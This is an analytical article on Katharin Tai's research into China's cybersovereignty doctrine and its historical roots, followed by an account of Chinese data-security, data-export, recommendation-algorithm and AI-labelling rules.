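# Katharin Tai on China's internet, data and AI rules

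## Katharin Tai's career and the questions behind the work

Katharin Tai is a German political scientist and journalist who studies how China governs the internet and data, both at home and in its diplomacy. Tai's main scholarly publication, *A historical explanation of Chinese cybersovereignty* (2022), written with the Oxford researcher Yuan Yi Zhu, is about the Chinese doctrine that a state's sovereignty extends to the internet (*wangluo zhuquan*). Chinese officials have promoted this doctrine abroad since 2014. Tai and Zhu look for its origins in Chinese arguments about sovereignty that began before the People's Republic. Journalists and many other scholars explain it by China's present political system, since a one-party government with the world's most extensive censorship regime has an obvious interest in telling other countries not to interfere with its network.

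### Oxford, journalism and DigiChina

Tai took a master's degree (MPhil) in International Relations at Oxford and worked there on Chinese cyber diplomacy, according to Tai's profile at DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy. Tai's interest in cybersovereignty dates from this period. Tai's *Cybersovereignty as a Narrative in Chinese Foreign Policy* was presented in 2017, while Tai was still a student, at the 58th public meeting of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. Three years earlier, the head of China's new internet agency had set out his government's approach to internet governance at an ICANN meeting in London.

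The talk's title uses the word "narrative", whereas scholars usually treated cybersovereignty as either a plan for reforming international institutions or a proposed rule of conduct for states. Tai and Zhu later found both descriptions inadequate. They first searched Chinese government websites for the term in 2017 and returned to the material in 2019 and 2020. Some of the documents seem to have been censored since, so a scholar who repeated the search would probably find fewer.

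Tai has also worked as a freelance journalist in English and German. The speaker profile *Katharin Tai*, published by re:publica for its 2022 conference on digital society in Berlin, describes Tai's beat as the intersection of activism, technology and politics in China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Tai appeared there with Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, in a session on what others could learn from the city's protests about fighting authoritarianism. The 2022 article's claim that authoritarian rule only partly explains Chinese internet policy is not a defence of that policy, though readers who don't know the rest of Tai's work might take it for one.

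Tai also co-runs *Fernostwärts* (roughly, "towards the Far East"), a German podcast and newsletter. re:publica described the podcast as the longest-running one about East Asia in Germany and the newsletter as the only one on the region in German. In each podcast episode, Tai and her co-host, Nils Wieland, explain the history behind a current topic. The topics vary widely. Episode 63, for example, is a conversation in English of more than an hour with the scholar Virginia Conn about Chinese science fiction. The newsletter's 24th issue, *Ein Rave in China, Asyl für Hongkong* ("A rave in China, asylum for Hong Kong"), promised readers the main events of the past two weeks in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, with links for anyone who had time for more.

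DigiChina serves a more specialised audience. Graham Webster leads it, and according to Stanford FSI's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, its purpose is to let English-speaking readers debate Chinese technology policy from primary sources. It is based at Stanford and partnered with New America, a Washington think tank that published much of its early work. By the time of the interview, its contributors had produced more than 80 translations and analyses of laws, regulations, policy documents and speeches.

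New America's *Translation* (2019) of a draft regulation on data security is typical of DigiChina's work. The Chinese authorities released the draft on 28 May 2019, and a full English version of its 40 articles was online three days later, with four weeks left for public comment. An editor's note described where the draft fitted among existing laws and which parts were new, including provisions on content that algorithms select for a user and on social media posts written by AI. This speed matters because foreign companies and governments can respond to a draft only before it is final. But DigiChina is a collective project. Its translations reproduce what Chinese agencies wrote, and its analyses give the views of whoever signed them, so neither can be treated as Tai's own opinions.

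### The doctorate at MIT

Tai had moved to the political science department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by January 2022, when the article with Zhu appeared. The best public record of the doctoral project comes from the Taiwan Fellowship, a government scheme that brings foreign scholars to the island for research. It made Tai a fellow in 2024 and recorded the dissertation's main title as "The Bureaucratic Ghost in the High-Tech Machine".

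The subtitle gives the question of how a state's bureaucracies shape its governance of advanced technology, and where they hinder or enable it. Governments announce ambitions for advanced technology, but offices with their own habits, staff and rivalries have to carry them out, so what a state can do with technology depends partly on its existing administration. For the fellowship, Tai planned to research the dissertation's third chapter, on information technology and state power in "Cold War autocracies", with Taiwan as the case. Taiwan counts as one because the Kuomintang, the nationalist party that lost the Chinese civil war, governed it under martial law until 1987. A November 2025 profile of Tai listed East German computing among the subjects of the doctorate, along with Chinese politics, technology policy and bureaucracy.

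This looks like a historical comparison, though the choice of cases is the only evidence for that. East Germany was a communist state with a planned economy, while Taiwan was an anti-communist state with a market economy and close American ties. If officials in both places met similar obstacles when they tried to use computers to govern, the ordinary workings of bureaucracy would explain those obstacles better than ideology. The same profile still described the doctorate as in progress, so it is too early to credit it with findings.

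This project connects to earlier work in which Tai and Zhu noticed that different parts of the Chinese government used the word "cybersovereignty" for different purposes, each according to its own concerns. To understand why, one has to know who makes internet policy in China.

### Who makes internet policy in China

Several ministries handle internet policy because the internet affects each one's work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the telecommunications industry. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and investigates online crime. The Ministry of Defence deals with threats to military networks, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates with other states. Until 2014, no single body was well placed to make the ministries agree.

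The government's answer was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Tai and Zhu describe its task as coordinating overlapping issues that parts of a "fractured bureaucracy" had handled before. It now leads on rules for online content, data and algorithms. Its first director, Lu Wei, the official who spoke at ICANN's London meeting, reportedly had great influence over internet policy at home and abroad until he lost the post in 2016. Authorities later investigated him for corruption. Tai and Zhu think that Lu in particular drove the promotion of cybersovereignty, noting that the term did not appear in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, for 15 months after his departure. They acknowledge that censors could also have caused this gap by removing articles later.

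The CAC coordinates the ministries and has not replaced them. The 2019 draft that DigiChina translated shows how the agency planned to divide the work. The Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization, a Party body, would lead, and the CAC and its local offices would guide and supervise. A company would need permission from its industry's regulator to send "important data" abroad, meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health. It would go to the provincial cyberspace office only if it was unclear which regulator was responsible. The CAC would work with the market regulators to certify companies' data practices. Under the same rule, a bank, a hospital and a map-maker could therefore answer to three different authorities.

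Three national laws underlie most of this regulation. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 June 2017, sets duties for those who own or run networks. According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases Draft Measures for the Administration of Data Security* (2019), these include telling people what personal information they collect and why, and getting consent first. The Data Security Law of 2021 grades data by its importance to the state and sets duties for each grade. The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, covers the handling of personal information, including its transfer abroad.

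### Who governs the internet between states

No single treaty or organisation governs the internet internationally, and scholars usually sort the existing arrangements into two models. In the state-centred model, governments make the decisions, and the standard example is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members are states. In the multi-stakeholder model, companies, engineers and civil society groups also take part, and the standard example is ICANN, a private non-profit organisation in California.

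Observers generally place China in the state-centred camp. In 2012 it joined a failed attempt to give the ITU a larger role in running the internet. The underlying worry is older. Tai and Zhu cite a 2006 article in a Chinese financial newspaper whose author explained the Domain Name System, the directory that turns a web address into a numerical one, and warned that whoever controlled it could cut China off from the rest of the world. The author concluded that American interests dominated the organisation in charge, whether or not it was private, because it originated in the United States. For a Chinese official who shared that fear, a body in which every state has a seat would be safer.

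The two models differ less in practice than their labels suggest. Tai and Zhu observe that no government today defends a cyberspace without states, like the one the American activist John Perry Barlow declared in 1996. The United States is a leading advocate of internet freedom, but its CLOUD Act requires American companies to hand over data for investigations even if they store it abroad. Private Chinese organisations have attended ICANN's meetings in growing numbers.

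ICANN and the ITU also have less power than the heated debate implies. Their mandates are purely technical, and national governments decide what people may read online and how companies treat personal data. China therefore needs nobody's permission to censor its own network or keep data at home, and it had been censoring for years before its diplomats took up cybersovereignty. It is a little odd, then, that they campaigned so hard for a right that no international body could take away.

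### Three disputes

One explanation for why Chinese officials speak of sovereignty is that autocrats want legitimacy as well as control. On this view, Beijing uses the language because it is a one-party state, and Russia is its natural partner because it shares the same interests. Tai and Zhu reply that the choice of words is "a Chinese rather than an authoritarian phenomenon". They accept that the doctrine can serve authoritarian ends, but deny that those ends explain why Chinese officials chose the language of sovereignty when they could have made the same demands in other terms, such as national security or fairness between rich and poor countries. If the regime explains the language, other autocracies should adopt it readily and a more liberal China should drop it. If China's history explains it, the language should also appear in Chinese policy areas that have nothing to do with censorship,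 and it might well outlast the present government. Tai has written more directly on this dispute than on any other.

Observers disagree about what China's rules on data and algorithms are for, and the 2019 draft illustrates why. Its opening article lists national security, the public interest and citizens' rights as aims, and a later article gives security and economic development equal weight. The draft forbids companies to bundle services to push users into giving up their data, and also requires companies to supply data to central government departments that request it for purposes such as national security or "social management". It can be read as consumer protection, state security or industrial policy, and each reading is partly right. Tai's scholarly work covers data policy only in passing. The 2022 article notes that Chinese diplomacy had begun to give data governance more prominence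 after 2016, and that the "data security initiative" of the foreign minister, Wang Yi, came with more concrete proposals than cybersovereignty ever had. Other scholars have done most of the research on the purposes of the domestic rules.

Tai and Zhu doubt that China offers other states a definite programme for governing the internet, a question they address at some length as a step in their argument about history. They write that Chinese officials have never defined cybersovereignty and, since the failure of 2012, have made no major attempt to reform the institutions they criticise. Researchers at the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 are much more worried. In a Global Voices interview, *How China’s model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia* (2025), they say they expect Chinese methods of control through AI to spread along the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital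 cooperation and infrastructure abroad, because Beijing signs technology agreements with partner countries while promoting its own practice in cybersecurity and AI governance as a model.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, since a government can buy Chinese cameras and copy a Chinese regulation without anyone in Beijing having drawn up a doctrine for it to follow. They do disagree directly about technical standards, the detailed specifications that let products from different makers work together. ARTICLE 19's researchers cite China's effort to have the ITU adopt its facial recognition standards as a sign of its growing power over international norms. Some years earlier, Tai and Zhu studied Chinese companies' part in standard-setting and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that Chinese actors might be settling into the existing system. The ARTICLE 19 assessment is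 more recent, and the facial recognition case is at least one concrete proposal. But the assessment's larger claim is a forecast about what other governments will do, and a list of signed agreements is weak evidence for that until someone checks what those governments later adopted.

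## Why China speaks of sovereignty over the internet

### The authoritarian explanation

The simplest explanation is that the Communist Party wants to control what people in China read and write, and "sovereignty" makes that control sound respectable. McKune and Ahmed (2018) make this case in detail in *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China's Internet Sovereignty Agenda*. They describe cybersovereignty as an attempt to use one of the best-established principles of international law to justify an authoritarian priority, the regime's absolute control over what its population does online.

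Some of their best evidence comes from Chinese authors who write openly about what they fear. Ye Zheng, a scholar affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), argued in 2015 that a state that gives up sovereignty over its internet loses control of public opinion, which leads to unrest and a direct challenge to state power. Ye and a co-author had earlier treated the Arab Spring as an example of this. Another commentator drew the same lesson from the collapse of the Soviet Union. In all these examples, the danger is that citizens will turn against their own government. Elected governments have less reason to centre their internet policy on that worry.

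China's choice of partners also fits this explanation. China and Russia lead the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a regional security body they founded with four Central Asian states. The SCO's 2009 agreement on information security listed any information harmful to a country's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" as a threat. At a joint exercise in the Chinese city of Xiamen in 2015, officials practised tracing and arresting people who had posted messages inciting terrorism, separatism or extremism. China and Russia have also passed similar laws on storing data locally, registering users under their real names and restricting software that gets round website blocks.

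McKune and Ahmed also argue that the Chinese doctrine has a weak claim to be law. In a 1986 judgment on American actions in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that one state's intervention in another's affairs is wrongful when it uses coercion. The Chinese doctrine also condemns mere influence, and it covers journalists, companies and activists as well as states. This difference supports the authoritarian explanation too. Officials who were only applying an old principle to a new technology would have had no reason to extend it, and they extended it just where the Party feels vulnerable.

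The weakness of McKune and Ahmed's study is its sample of ten Chinese texts, which they chose from more than twenty to represent academics, officers and regulators. Ten texts can show that people close to the state held a view, but not how common it was or what else "sovereignty" meant to those who used the word.

### Counting the word

Tai and Zhu read much more, searching the websites of the CAC and four ministries and collecting 133 articles from the print edition of the *People's Daily*. They also collected 199 pieces from the Cyber Strategy Forum, a series by academics and policy professionals that the newspaper republished from the journal *China Information Security* between 2014 and 2017, and read the journal's own articles on cybersovereignty up to 2017. They coded the texts by marking each passage that defined cybersovereignty or linked it to a specific policy, and sorted them by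 type of publication and, where they knew it, the author's affiliation.

The approach comes from the political scientist Allen Carlson, who distinguishes between official definitions of sovereignty, debate among policy elites, and what diplomats do in practice. Tai and Zhu study the definitions and the debate but deliberately leave out practice, because they worry that a researcher who starts from policy will treat everything China does online as an application of cybersovereignty. Their article therefore can't show whether the word ever changed what an official did.

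On the government websites, Tai and Zhu found 73 mentions in documents from the CAC, 38 from the foreign ministry, 16 from the defence ministry, 8 from the industry and information technology ministry and 5 from the public security ministry. These counts are hard to compare because the CAC's 73 all date from October 2014 to November 2016, and Tai and Zhu don't report how many documents each body published altogether. An agency that deals only with the internet will also naturally use internet vocabulary more often than a foreign ministry. But a defender of the authoritarian explanation could point out that the CAC, which had the most mentions, was in charge of online content.

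The yearly counts that Tai and Zhu give for the *People's Daily* and academic journals show when the word took off:

| Year | *People's Daily* | Academic journals |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0 | 5 |
| 2012 | 2 | 9 |
| 2013 | 5 | 13 |
| 2014 | 15 | 33 |
| 2015 | 14 | 64 |
| 2016 | 44 | 132 |
| 2017 | 23 | 144 |
| 2018 | 15 | 72 |
| 2019 | 13 | 95 |

The newspaper column adds up to 131, two short of the 133 articles. The total is only 103 by 2017, the stated end of the study period, so the sample seems to run to 2019. This inconsistency is harmless.

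The claim that the *People's Daily* avoided the word for 15 months after Lu Wei's departure is harder to reconcile with the table. Lu lost his post at the CAC at the end of June 2016, so the 15 months would have ended at the end of September 2017. All 44 mentions in 2016 would then have to come from the first half of the year, and all 23 in 2017 from the last three months, which is possible but would be strange. If the 15 months started with the corruption investigation, which the Party announced in November 2017, the claim is wrong, because the table shows 15 mentions in 2018.

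Wording may account for part of the gap. Chinese authors also use a longer form, *wangluo kongjian zhuquan* ("cyberspace sovereignty"), which an exact search for the shorter term would miss. Fang, Zou and Zhu (2016), in *Research on Cyberspace Sovereignty*, list both forms among their keywords. The government was also still discussing sovereignty during the supposed silence. In March 2017, it presented its International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace, which Creemers (2020), in *China's conception of cyber sovereignty*, considers the most elaborate discussion of sovereignty in any of the policy documents.

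So the evidence for Lu's personal influence is stronger for the early period than for the later one. Within months of the CAC's founding in 2014, the term had moved from specialist debate to the agency's first World Internet Conference, in Wuzhen. But the term's use in the newspaper jumped most in 2016, just after Xi Jinping praised cybersovereignty at the second Wuzhen conference in December 2015. A speech by the head of the Party seems to explain that jump at least as well as an agency director's enthusiasm does.

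Deleted documents also distort the counts. The deletions after the first search seem to have affected CAC publications most. If earlier deletions followed the same pattern, the true figure for the CAC is higher than 73 and its lead over the ministries is larger. The decline after 2016 is less certain, because outsiders don't know which years' documents the censors deleted most. The journals offer a rough check. Their mentions halved between 2017 and 2018, a year after the newspaper's fell, so interest probably did drop.

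### What the army and the diplomats meant by it

The article's argument depends more on the content of the texts than on these totals. After the government used the term in a White Paper in 2010, authors affiliated with the PLA began using it to mean defence against online attacks. One wrote about building a "cyber border defence", and another about a new battlefield. Commentators closer to the foreign ministry used the term to call for equality between states in the bodies that run the internet. They were fewer and less prominent, and they offered no clear plan for reform.

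Tai and Zhu point out that neither group needed the word "cybersovereignty", since national security and a fairer international order had both been goals of the People's Republic since 1949. After 2014 the word took on still more meanings. Writers in official and semi-official publications used it for independence from foreign technology, the protection of Chinese data, the blocking of harmful information, and also the free flow of data that the technology industry needed, so people could have cited it to argue for or against almost any restriction.

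The authoritarian explanation suggests that the word would mostly mean censorship, so this variety counts against it, though less than it first seems to. McKune and Ahmed also find defence and governance dimensions in the doctrine, along with a third, the exclusion of outside influence on Chinese society. Ye Zheng, a military author, wrote about public opinion as well as borders, so the army's use of the term was not purely about defence against attack.

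Creemers finds more order in the doctrine than Tai and Zhu do. Creemers draws three principles from official documents: governments have sovereign rights against other governments, they have authority over all companies and private groups, domestic and foreign, and states are equal in governing the internet. Tai and Zhu treat this as one of several conflicting interpretations. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of texts. Creemers works mainly from officials' carefully drafted speeches, laws and strategies, while Tai and Zhu add hundreds of pieces by officers, scholars and commentators, who were bound to be less consistent. Creemers also concedes that the official wording is vague and, citing Zeng, Stevens and Chen (2017), that Chinese authors argue about what the principle requires in particular cases.

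Tai and Zhu explain the term's vagueness in two ways that don't fit together very well. In one passage they infer from a decade without clarification that the flexibility is "by design". In another they describe confusion, with each agency filling an empty term with its own priorities. They cite the China scholar Michael Schoenhals, who observed that Chinese political slogans often spread before anyone has settled their meaning, which leaves room for lower-level officials to experiment. Confusion seems better supported, because they cite no document showing that anyone decided to keep the term open.

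### Compound sovereignty

Many people used the word "sovereignty" even if it added nothing to these policies. Tai and Zhu begin their explanation in the nineteenth century. Until then, Chinese political thought had no concept of sovereignty. Its framework was *tianxia* ("all under Heaven"), in which the world was ordered around China and the emperor claimed authority over all of it. The idea of separate, equal, sovereign states arrived in the middle of the century, as Western powers, and later Japan, were forcing China into what Chinese historians call the unequal treaties.

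Under these treaties China ceded territory, lost the power to set its own tariffs and accepted extraterritoriality, which meant foreigners in China answered to their own countries' courts. Chinese people thus learned what sovereignty was as they were losing it. Both the republican and the communist governments made recovering it a national mission. Reformers even justified introducing Western-style medicine as part of that mission.

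Creemers tells a similar story, with a turning point at the end of the First World War, when China expected to regain the territory Germany had held in Shandong. The diplomat Wellington Koo argued for this on the principle of self-determination, but the victors gave the territory to Japan. Protests followed in China, along with a nationalist cultural movement and the founding of the Communist Party. This matters for Tai and Zhu's case because the one-party state did not yet exist, so the protesters were not repeating its propaganda.

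Tai and Zhu argue that this history led to a habit they call compound sovereignty. A speaker attaches the word "sovereignty" to a policy area and so presents an ordinary regulatory matter as one of national survival. Chinese texts speak of cultural, judicial and communications sovereignty, among others. What these terms cover is usually unremarkable. "Currency sovereignty", for example, includes a state's power to issue its own money, which nobody disputes. Academics had used the term since the 1990s, but it became prominent in official statements only when foreigners criticised China's monetary policy.

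"Education sovereignty", which means only that China may decide what its schools teach, was also an academic term from the 1990s that was little known outside academia. After Xi came to power in 2012 and began a campaign against "Western values", official and semi-official texts used the term much more often. In 2016 it became part of the justification for a crackdown on foreign curricula and international schools.

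These examples show that the habit extends beyond internet policy, but they don't support Tai and Zhu's historical explanation equally. Currency sovereignty is strong evidence for it because currency has little to do with controlling ideas. Education sovereignty is weaker evidence because the government promoted it to keep foreign ideas out of classrooms, which is also what we would expect if the Party's fear of such ideas drove the whole vocabulary. A full list of sovereignty compounds, with dates and the policies behind each, would test the explanation better than two cases can.

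### Clinton's speech and the White Paper

To explain what such terms do, Tai and Zhu borrow the idea of a sovereignty game from the political scientists Rebecca Adler-Nissen and Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen. It treats a claim to sovereignty as a speech act, an utterance that does something, just as saying "I promise" creates an obligation. A government that calls the internet a matter of sovereignty is trying to enlarge its authority there. According to Tai and Zhu, the game has three stages in China. The state first sees a threat to its authority in some area, often from growing foreign influence. It then reasserts that authority by linking the area to sovereignty, and finally gains legitimacy at home as the nation's defender.

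In January 2010 Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, made "internet freedom" a priority of American foreign policy and criticised China by name for censorship. The *People's Daily* first responded by complaining of American hegemony, under a pseudonym it keeps for authoritative foreign policy editorials. By June the argument had changed, and the government's White Paper on the internet placed the network inside China under Chinese sovereignty and required everyone there to obey Chinese law. The White Paper never mentioned Clinton's agenda, but it defended practices she had attacked, especially censorship.

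Chinese officials' switch from accusing the United States of hegemony to claiming sovereignty is the most telling detail in the article, because it shows that they had another argument available and gave it up. Tai and Zhu see the switch as an escalation, given how much sovereignty matters to the Chinese state. They don't consider the simpler explanation that the government may have switched mainly to defend its censorship. It would have had good reason to do so whatever its history, since accusing the United States of hegemony doesn't justify anything China does, while claiming sovereignty lets China assert a right to censor.

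Chinese sources reported that Clinton supported a flow of information "free from state sovereignty", and Chinese authors widely quoted the remark as proof that internet freedom was meant to undermine the nation. Tai and Zhu found that she had not mentioned state sovereignty in any of her speeches on the subject. One of the works they cite for the false quotation is by Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China. Someone may have invented the remark, or a paraphrase may have been mistaken for a quotation. Either way, it spread because it fit what readers already thought the dispute was about. The similarity between the Chinese words for "human rights" (*renquan*) and "sovereignty" (*zhuquan*) may have helped, since they share the element *quan*, which can mean either a right or power.

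Tai and Zhu support the last stage with reasoning and little direct evidence. They note that many Chinese users dislike internet controls, and argue that the state can earn credit for those controls by presenting them as resistance to foreign encroachment. That is plausible in a country where, as they say, the public expects its government to defend sovereignty. But they cite no survey or experiment showing that the word "sovereignty" makes people more willing to accept blocked websites.

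The argument for sovereignty over the internet also has roots well before 2010. Thumfart (2024), in *Digital Sovereignty in China, Russia, and India*, traces the idea to debates at UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in the 1970s and 1980s. India, Cuba, Tunisia and others, with Soviet and Chinese support, demanded "cultural sovereignty" against a flow of news and entertainment that ran almost entirely from rich countries to poor ones. In 1998 Gong Wenxiang of Peking University applied these arguments to "information sovereignty", in an essay that invoked the Opium War and complained about rock music, MTV and CNN. Chinese diplomats were already calling for more governmental control of the internet during a UN summit process between 2002 and 2005. Clinton's speech may well explain the White Paper's tone, but it can't explain why China wanted authority over the internet or where the argument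 came from.

Thumfart's evidence also supports Tai and Zhu because it shows that some of China's early grievances had nothing to do with dissent. The internet's address system was built on the Roman alphabet. China introduced addresses in Chinese characters on its own in 2000, nine years before ICANN approved country domains in other scripts. Chinese scholars at the time saw the dominance of English online as a threat to their culture, a concern that a democratic China might have shared.

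### Can history and regime type be separated?

Tai and Zhu study only China, where both explanations predict the same thing. Their best answer is that communism can't be the cause, because republican governments also used the recovery of sovereignty to win support. But the Nationalists ruled through a single party for much of the republican period, so the comparison is between two largely authoritarian periods and does little to test whether authoritarian rule is the cause.

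The Party has also helped keep this history alive. Tai and Zhu write that the current regime, having lost class struggle as a source of legitimacy, has aggressively promoted the defence of sovereignty since the 1990s and so raised public expectations. Memories of the unequal treaties are older than the Party, but the Party controls how often people hear about them in schools and newspapers. Part of what Tai and Zhu attribute to history is therefore the regime's work.

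Creemers's explanation is more convincing because it shows when the two causes combined. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Western governments pressed China on human rights, and many Western observers expected its regime to fall like those of Eastern Europe. Chinese leaders concluded that foreigners wanted to bring them down. Fearing for its survival, the ruling party invoked sovereignty, a word that a century of humiliation had already made powerful. From then on, according to Creemers, the Chinese idea of sovereignty was chiefly about the integrity of the political system.

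Comparison with other countries would help, and Thumfart's chapter supplies some. Russia regulated the internet fairly liberally until 2011, when protesters used it to organise against a disputed parliamentary election. A wave of restrictive laws followed, and the phrase "sovereign internet" came from a politician's column in 2013, after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. Russia had no history of a century of unequal treaties, but it took up the language of sovereignty when its rulers felt threatened, and probably learned some of it from China through the SCO. The Soviet Union had also complained during the UNESCO debates that the proposals paid too little attention to sovereignty. These cases count against the claim that this emphasis on sovereignty is Chinese rather than authoritarian.

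India is a partial counterexample, because it is an electoral democracy with a colonial past and helped lead the campaign for cultural sovereignty at UNESCO. This suggests that many formerly colonised or subordinated countries share the relevant history with China. But Thumfart calls India's present approach "semi-authoritarian" and points to the Hindu nationalist government's internet shutdowns, so India is not a clean test either. European governments now also speak of digital sovereignty, but they do not claim a comparable right to censor.

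Taiwan might be the most useful comparison, though the article doesn't attempt it. Taiwan is a democracy whose government descends from the Chinese republic that fought to recover sovereignty before 1949. If Taiwanese officials also speak of compound sovereignties when foreign platforms or currencies worry them, that would considerably strengthen Tai and Zhu's explanation. If they don't, the reason might be democracy or Taiwan's own disputed sovereignty.

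*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) dates the first use of "Internet sovereignty" to the 2010 White Paper, and *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023), a study of China's personal information law, also dates the agenda to that year. But the term itself was already in use in 2000. Tai and Zhu's table includes a journal article that used it that year, and McKune and Ahmed discuss a 2000 article in which the engineer Ji Zhaojun compared sovereignty over the internet to sovereignty over airspace and the sea.

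New terms built on "sovereignty" have kept appearing. China Brief's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* describes an "AI sovereignty" that grew out of cybersovereignty and stresses each nation's right to regulate AI according to its own values. This is what one would expect from Tai and Zhu's account, since China depends on foreign suppliers for AI and fears foreign influence through it. But governments elsewhere have started using the same phrase, which makes it weaker evidence of a specifically Chinese habit.

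## China's rules on data, algorithms and AI

### A news app under the 2019 draft

The draft Data Security Management Measures of May 2019 never took effect under that name, but most of their ideas returned in later laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms to the Party's worries about Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm picks stories for each reader. Toutiao is made by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

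Under Article 15 of the draft, Toutiao would have had to file with its local cyberspace office if it collected important data or sensitive personal information for business purposes. The filing would have covered the purpose, scale and retention period of the collection, but not the data itself. Article 23 would have required the app to label stories and advertisements chosen using a reader's data as "targeted recommendation", and to let the reader turn targeting off. If the reader did so, the app would have had to delete the data it had already collected, such as device IDs, and could not have used it if the reader later turned targeting back on.

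Article 24 required machine-written news, posts and comments to carry the word "synthesized". It also barred companies from synthesising text "with the aim of seeking benefits". Read literally, that would have stopped a commercial news app from publishing automated stock reports, which the drafters probably didn't intend.

Under Article 28, the app would have needed approval before it sent important data abroad, but it was unclear whether data on its readers would count as important. In New America's translation, the draft's definition of important data generally excluded personal information but included "large-scale data on the population", without specifying how many people the data had to cover.

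Central government departments that requested data from the app under Article 36 had to keep the data safe and use it only for their duties. The draft did not mention a court order or any way for the company to object. A separate article waived the need for readers' consent where necessary for law enforcement or national security.

It isn't clear whether Tai helped translate the draft, but Tai co-wrote a short summary three weeks later. Tai and Webster (2019), in *DigiChina Digest*, highlighted the labels, the off switch and the definition of important data, a term they called "long-murky". They didn't say whether they thought the rules were good.

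### Grading data

The 2020 draft of the Data Security Law, which New America and DigiChina translated, graded data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm that a leak or misuse could do. It had a single category of important data, and each region and government department would write its own catalogue of that data. The final law, in force since September 2021, added a higher grade, core data, for matters such as national security and the "lifelines" of the economy, with fines of up to 10 million yuan for violations that endanger the state. Later technical standards call everything below these two grades general data.

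The law also gives the state fewer grounds for demanding company data than the 2019 draft did. The police and security services may demand data to protect national security or investigate crime, while the draft had also allowed requests for social management and economic regulation. Companies must cooperate with these demands. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures", but the law leaves the details to other state rules.

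The 2019 draft never used the word "sovereignty", while the Data Security Law opens with "national sovereignty, security, and development interests". This could be a case of compound sovereignty, the habit Tai and Zhu describe, but the phrase is standard in Chinese legislation, so it is weak evidence.

Many offices were responsible for the catalogues, and Kokas (2021) warned in *China's 2021 Data Security Law* that agencies might end up competing because each region and industry had to settle its own enforcement measures. The central government has since tried to coordinate the system. Its Network Data Security Management Regulations, which took effect in January 2025, set up a national mechanism to supervise the catalogues, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Latest Data Security Regulations Create Framework for Broad Domestic and Extraterritorial Supervision*.

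On 18 June 2026 the CAC and the ministries for industry and public security issued joint rules on risk assessment, which took effect on 20 August. CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that companies handling important data must assess their risks every year. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* (2026) argues that the measures make the 2025 regulations workable. Officials took six years to settle how companies should do the periodic assessments proposed in the 2020 draft law.

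### Sending data abroad

Two weeks after the 2019 draft, the CAC proposed separate rules for personal information leaving the country. According to Tai and Webster's digest, foreign lobbying and an American filing at the World Trade Organization had already made China reconsider parts of its 2017 proposals. Yet the new draft covered every "network operator", a much larger group than the operators of critical infrastructure named in the Cybersecurity Law.

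The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gave companies three main ways to send personal data abroad. They can pass a security assessment by the CAC, sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient and file it, or obtain a certificate from an approved body. The security assessment is the most demanding. Before applying for one, a company must examine factors including whether the export is necessary, how sensitive the data are, what risk they pose to national security and whether the recipient can protect them, according to a law-firm guide on Mondaq.

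In March 2024 the CAC issued new thresholds, counted from 1 January of each year:

| What the company sends abroad | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information of more than 1 million people, or sensitive information of 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information of fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certificate |
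| Ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |

Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment to export any personal information, unless an exemption applies. The exemptions include transfers that a company must make to book a customer's flight or manage its own staff. Companies don't have to treat data as important for this purpose unless a regulator has told them it is important or published a notice saying so.

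These rules are much looser than those of 2022, which required a company holding the personal information of more than a million people to get an assessment before exporting any of it. That requirement would have applied to every large news app. Now an app's obligations depend on how much personal information it sends abroad, and one that keeps its readers' data in China may have nothing to file.

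### Algorithms and AI

The political side of the algorithm rules predates the 2019 draft. In November 2018 the government told companies to assess their own security before launching services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capacity". Tai, Jonkhout and Webster (2018), in *DigiChina Digest*, reported these rules and noted that a day later the messaging app WeChat cut the number of public accounts an individual could run from two to one. The same two phrases now determine which algorithms and AI services companies must register with the CAC.

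The CAC proposed its rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. They kept the 2019 draft's option to turn off personalised recommendations, but not the duty to delete the data collected on users who do so. Users can also remove the tags an app uses to sort them. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that removing tags would change much. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), she observed that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, relies at least as much on which videos people watch and for how long as it does on tags. Turning personalisation off altogether would work, but few people would want an app like Douyin without it.

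The rules also bar companies from using data about customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Companies that use algorithms to dispatch food couriers must take account of the couriers' rights. Recommendations must promote "mainstream" values and not encourage addiction. The proposed maximum fine was 30,000 yuan, about $4,600. Creemers, in the same DigiChina piece, traced this to a 1996 ceiling on the fines ministries could impose. The final rules raised the maximum to 100,000 yuan, which is still trivial for ByteDance.

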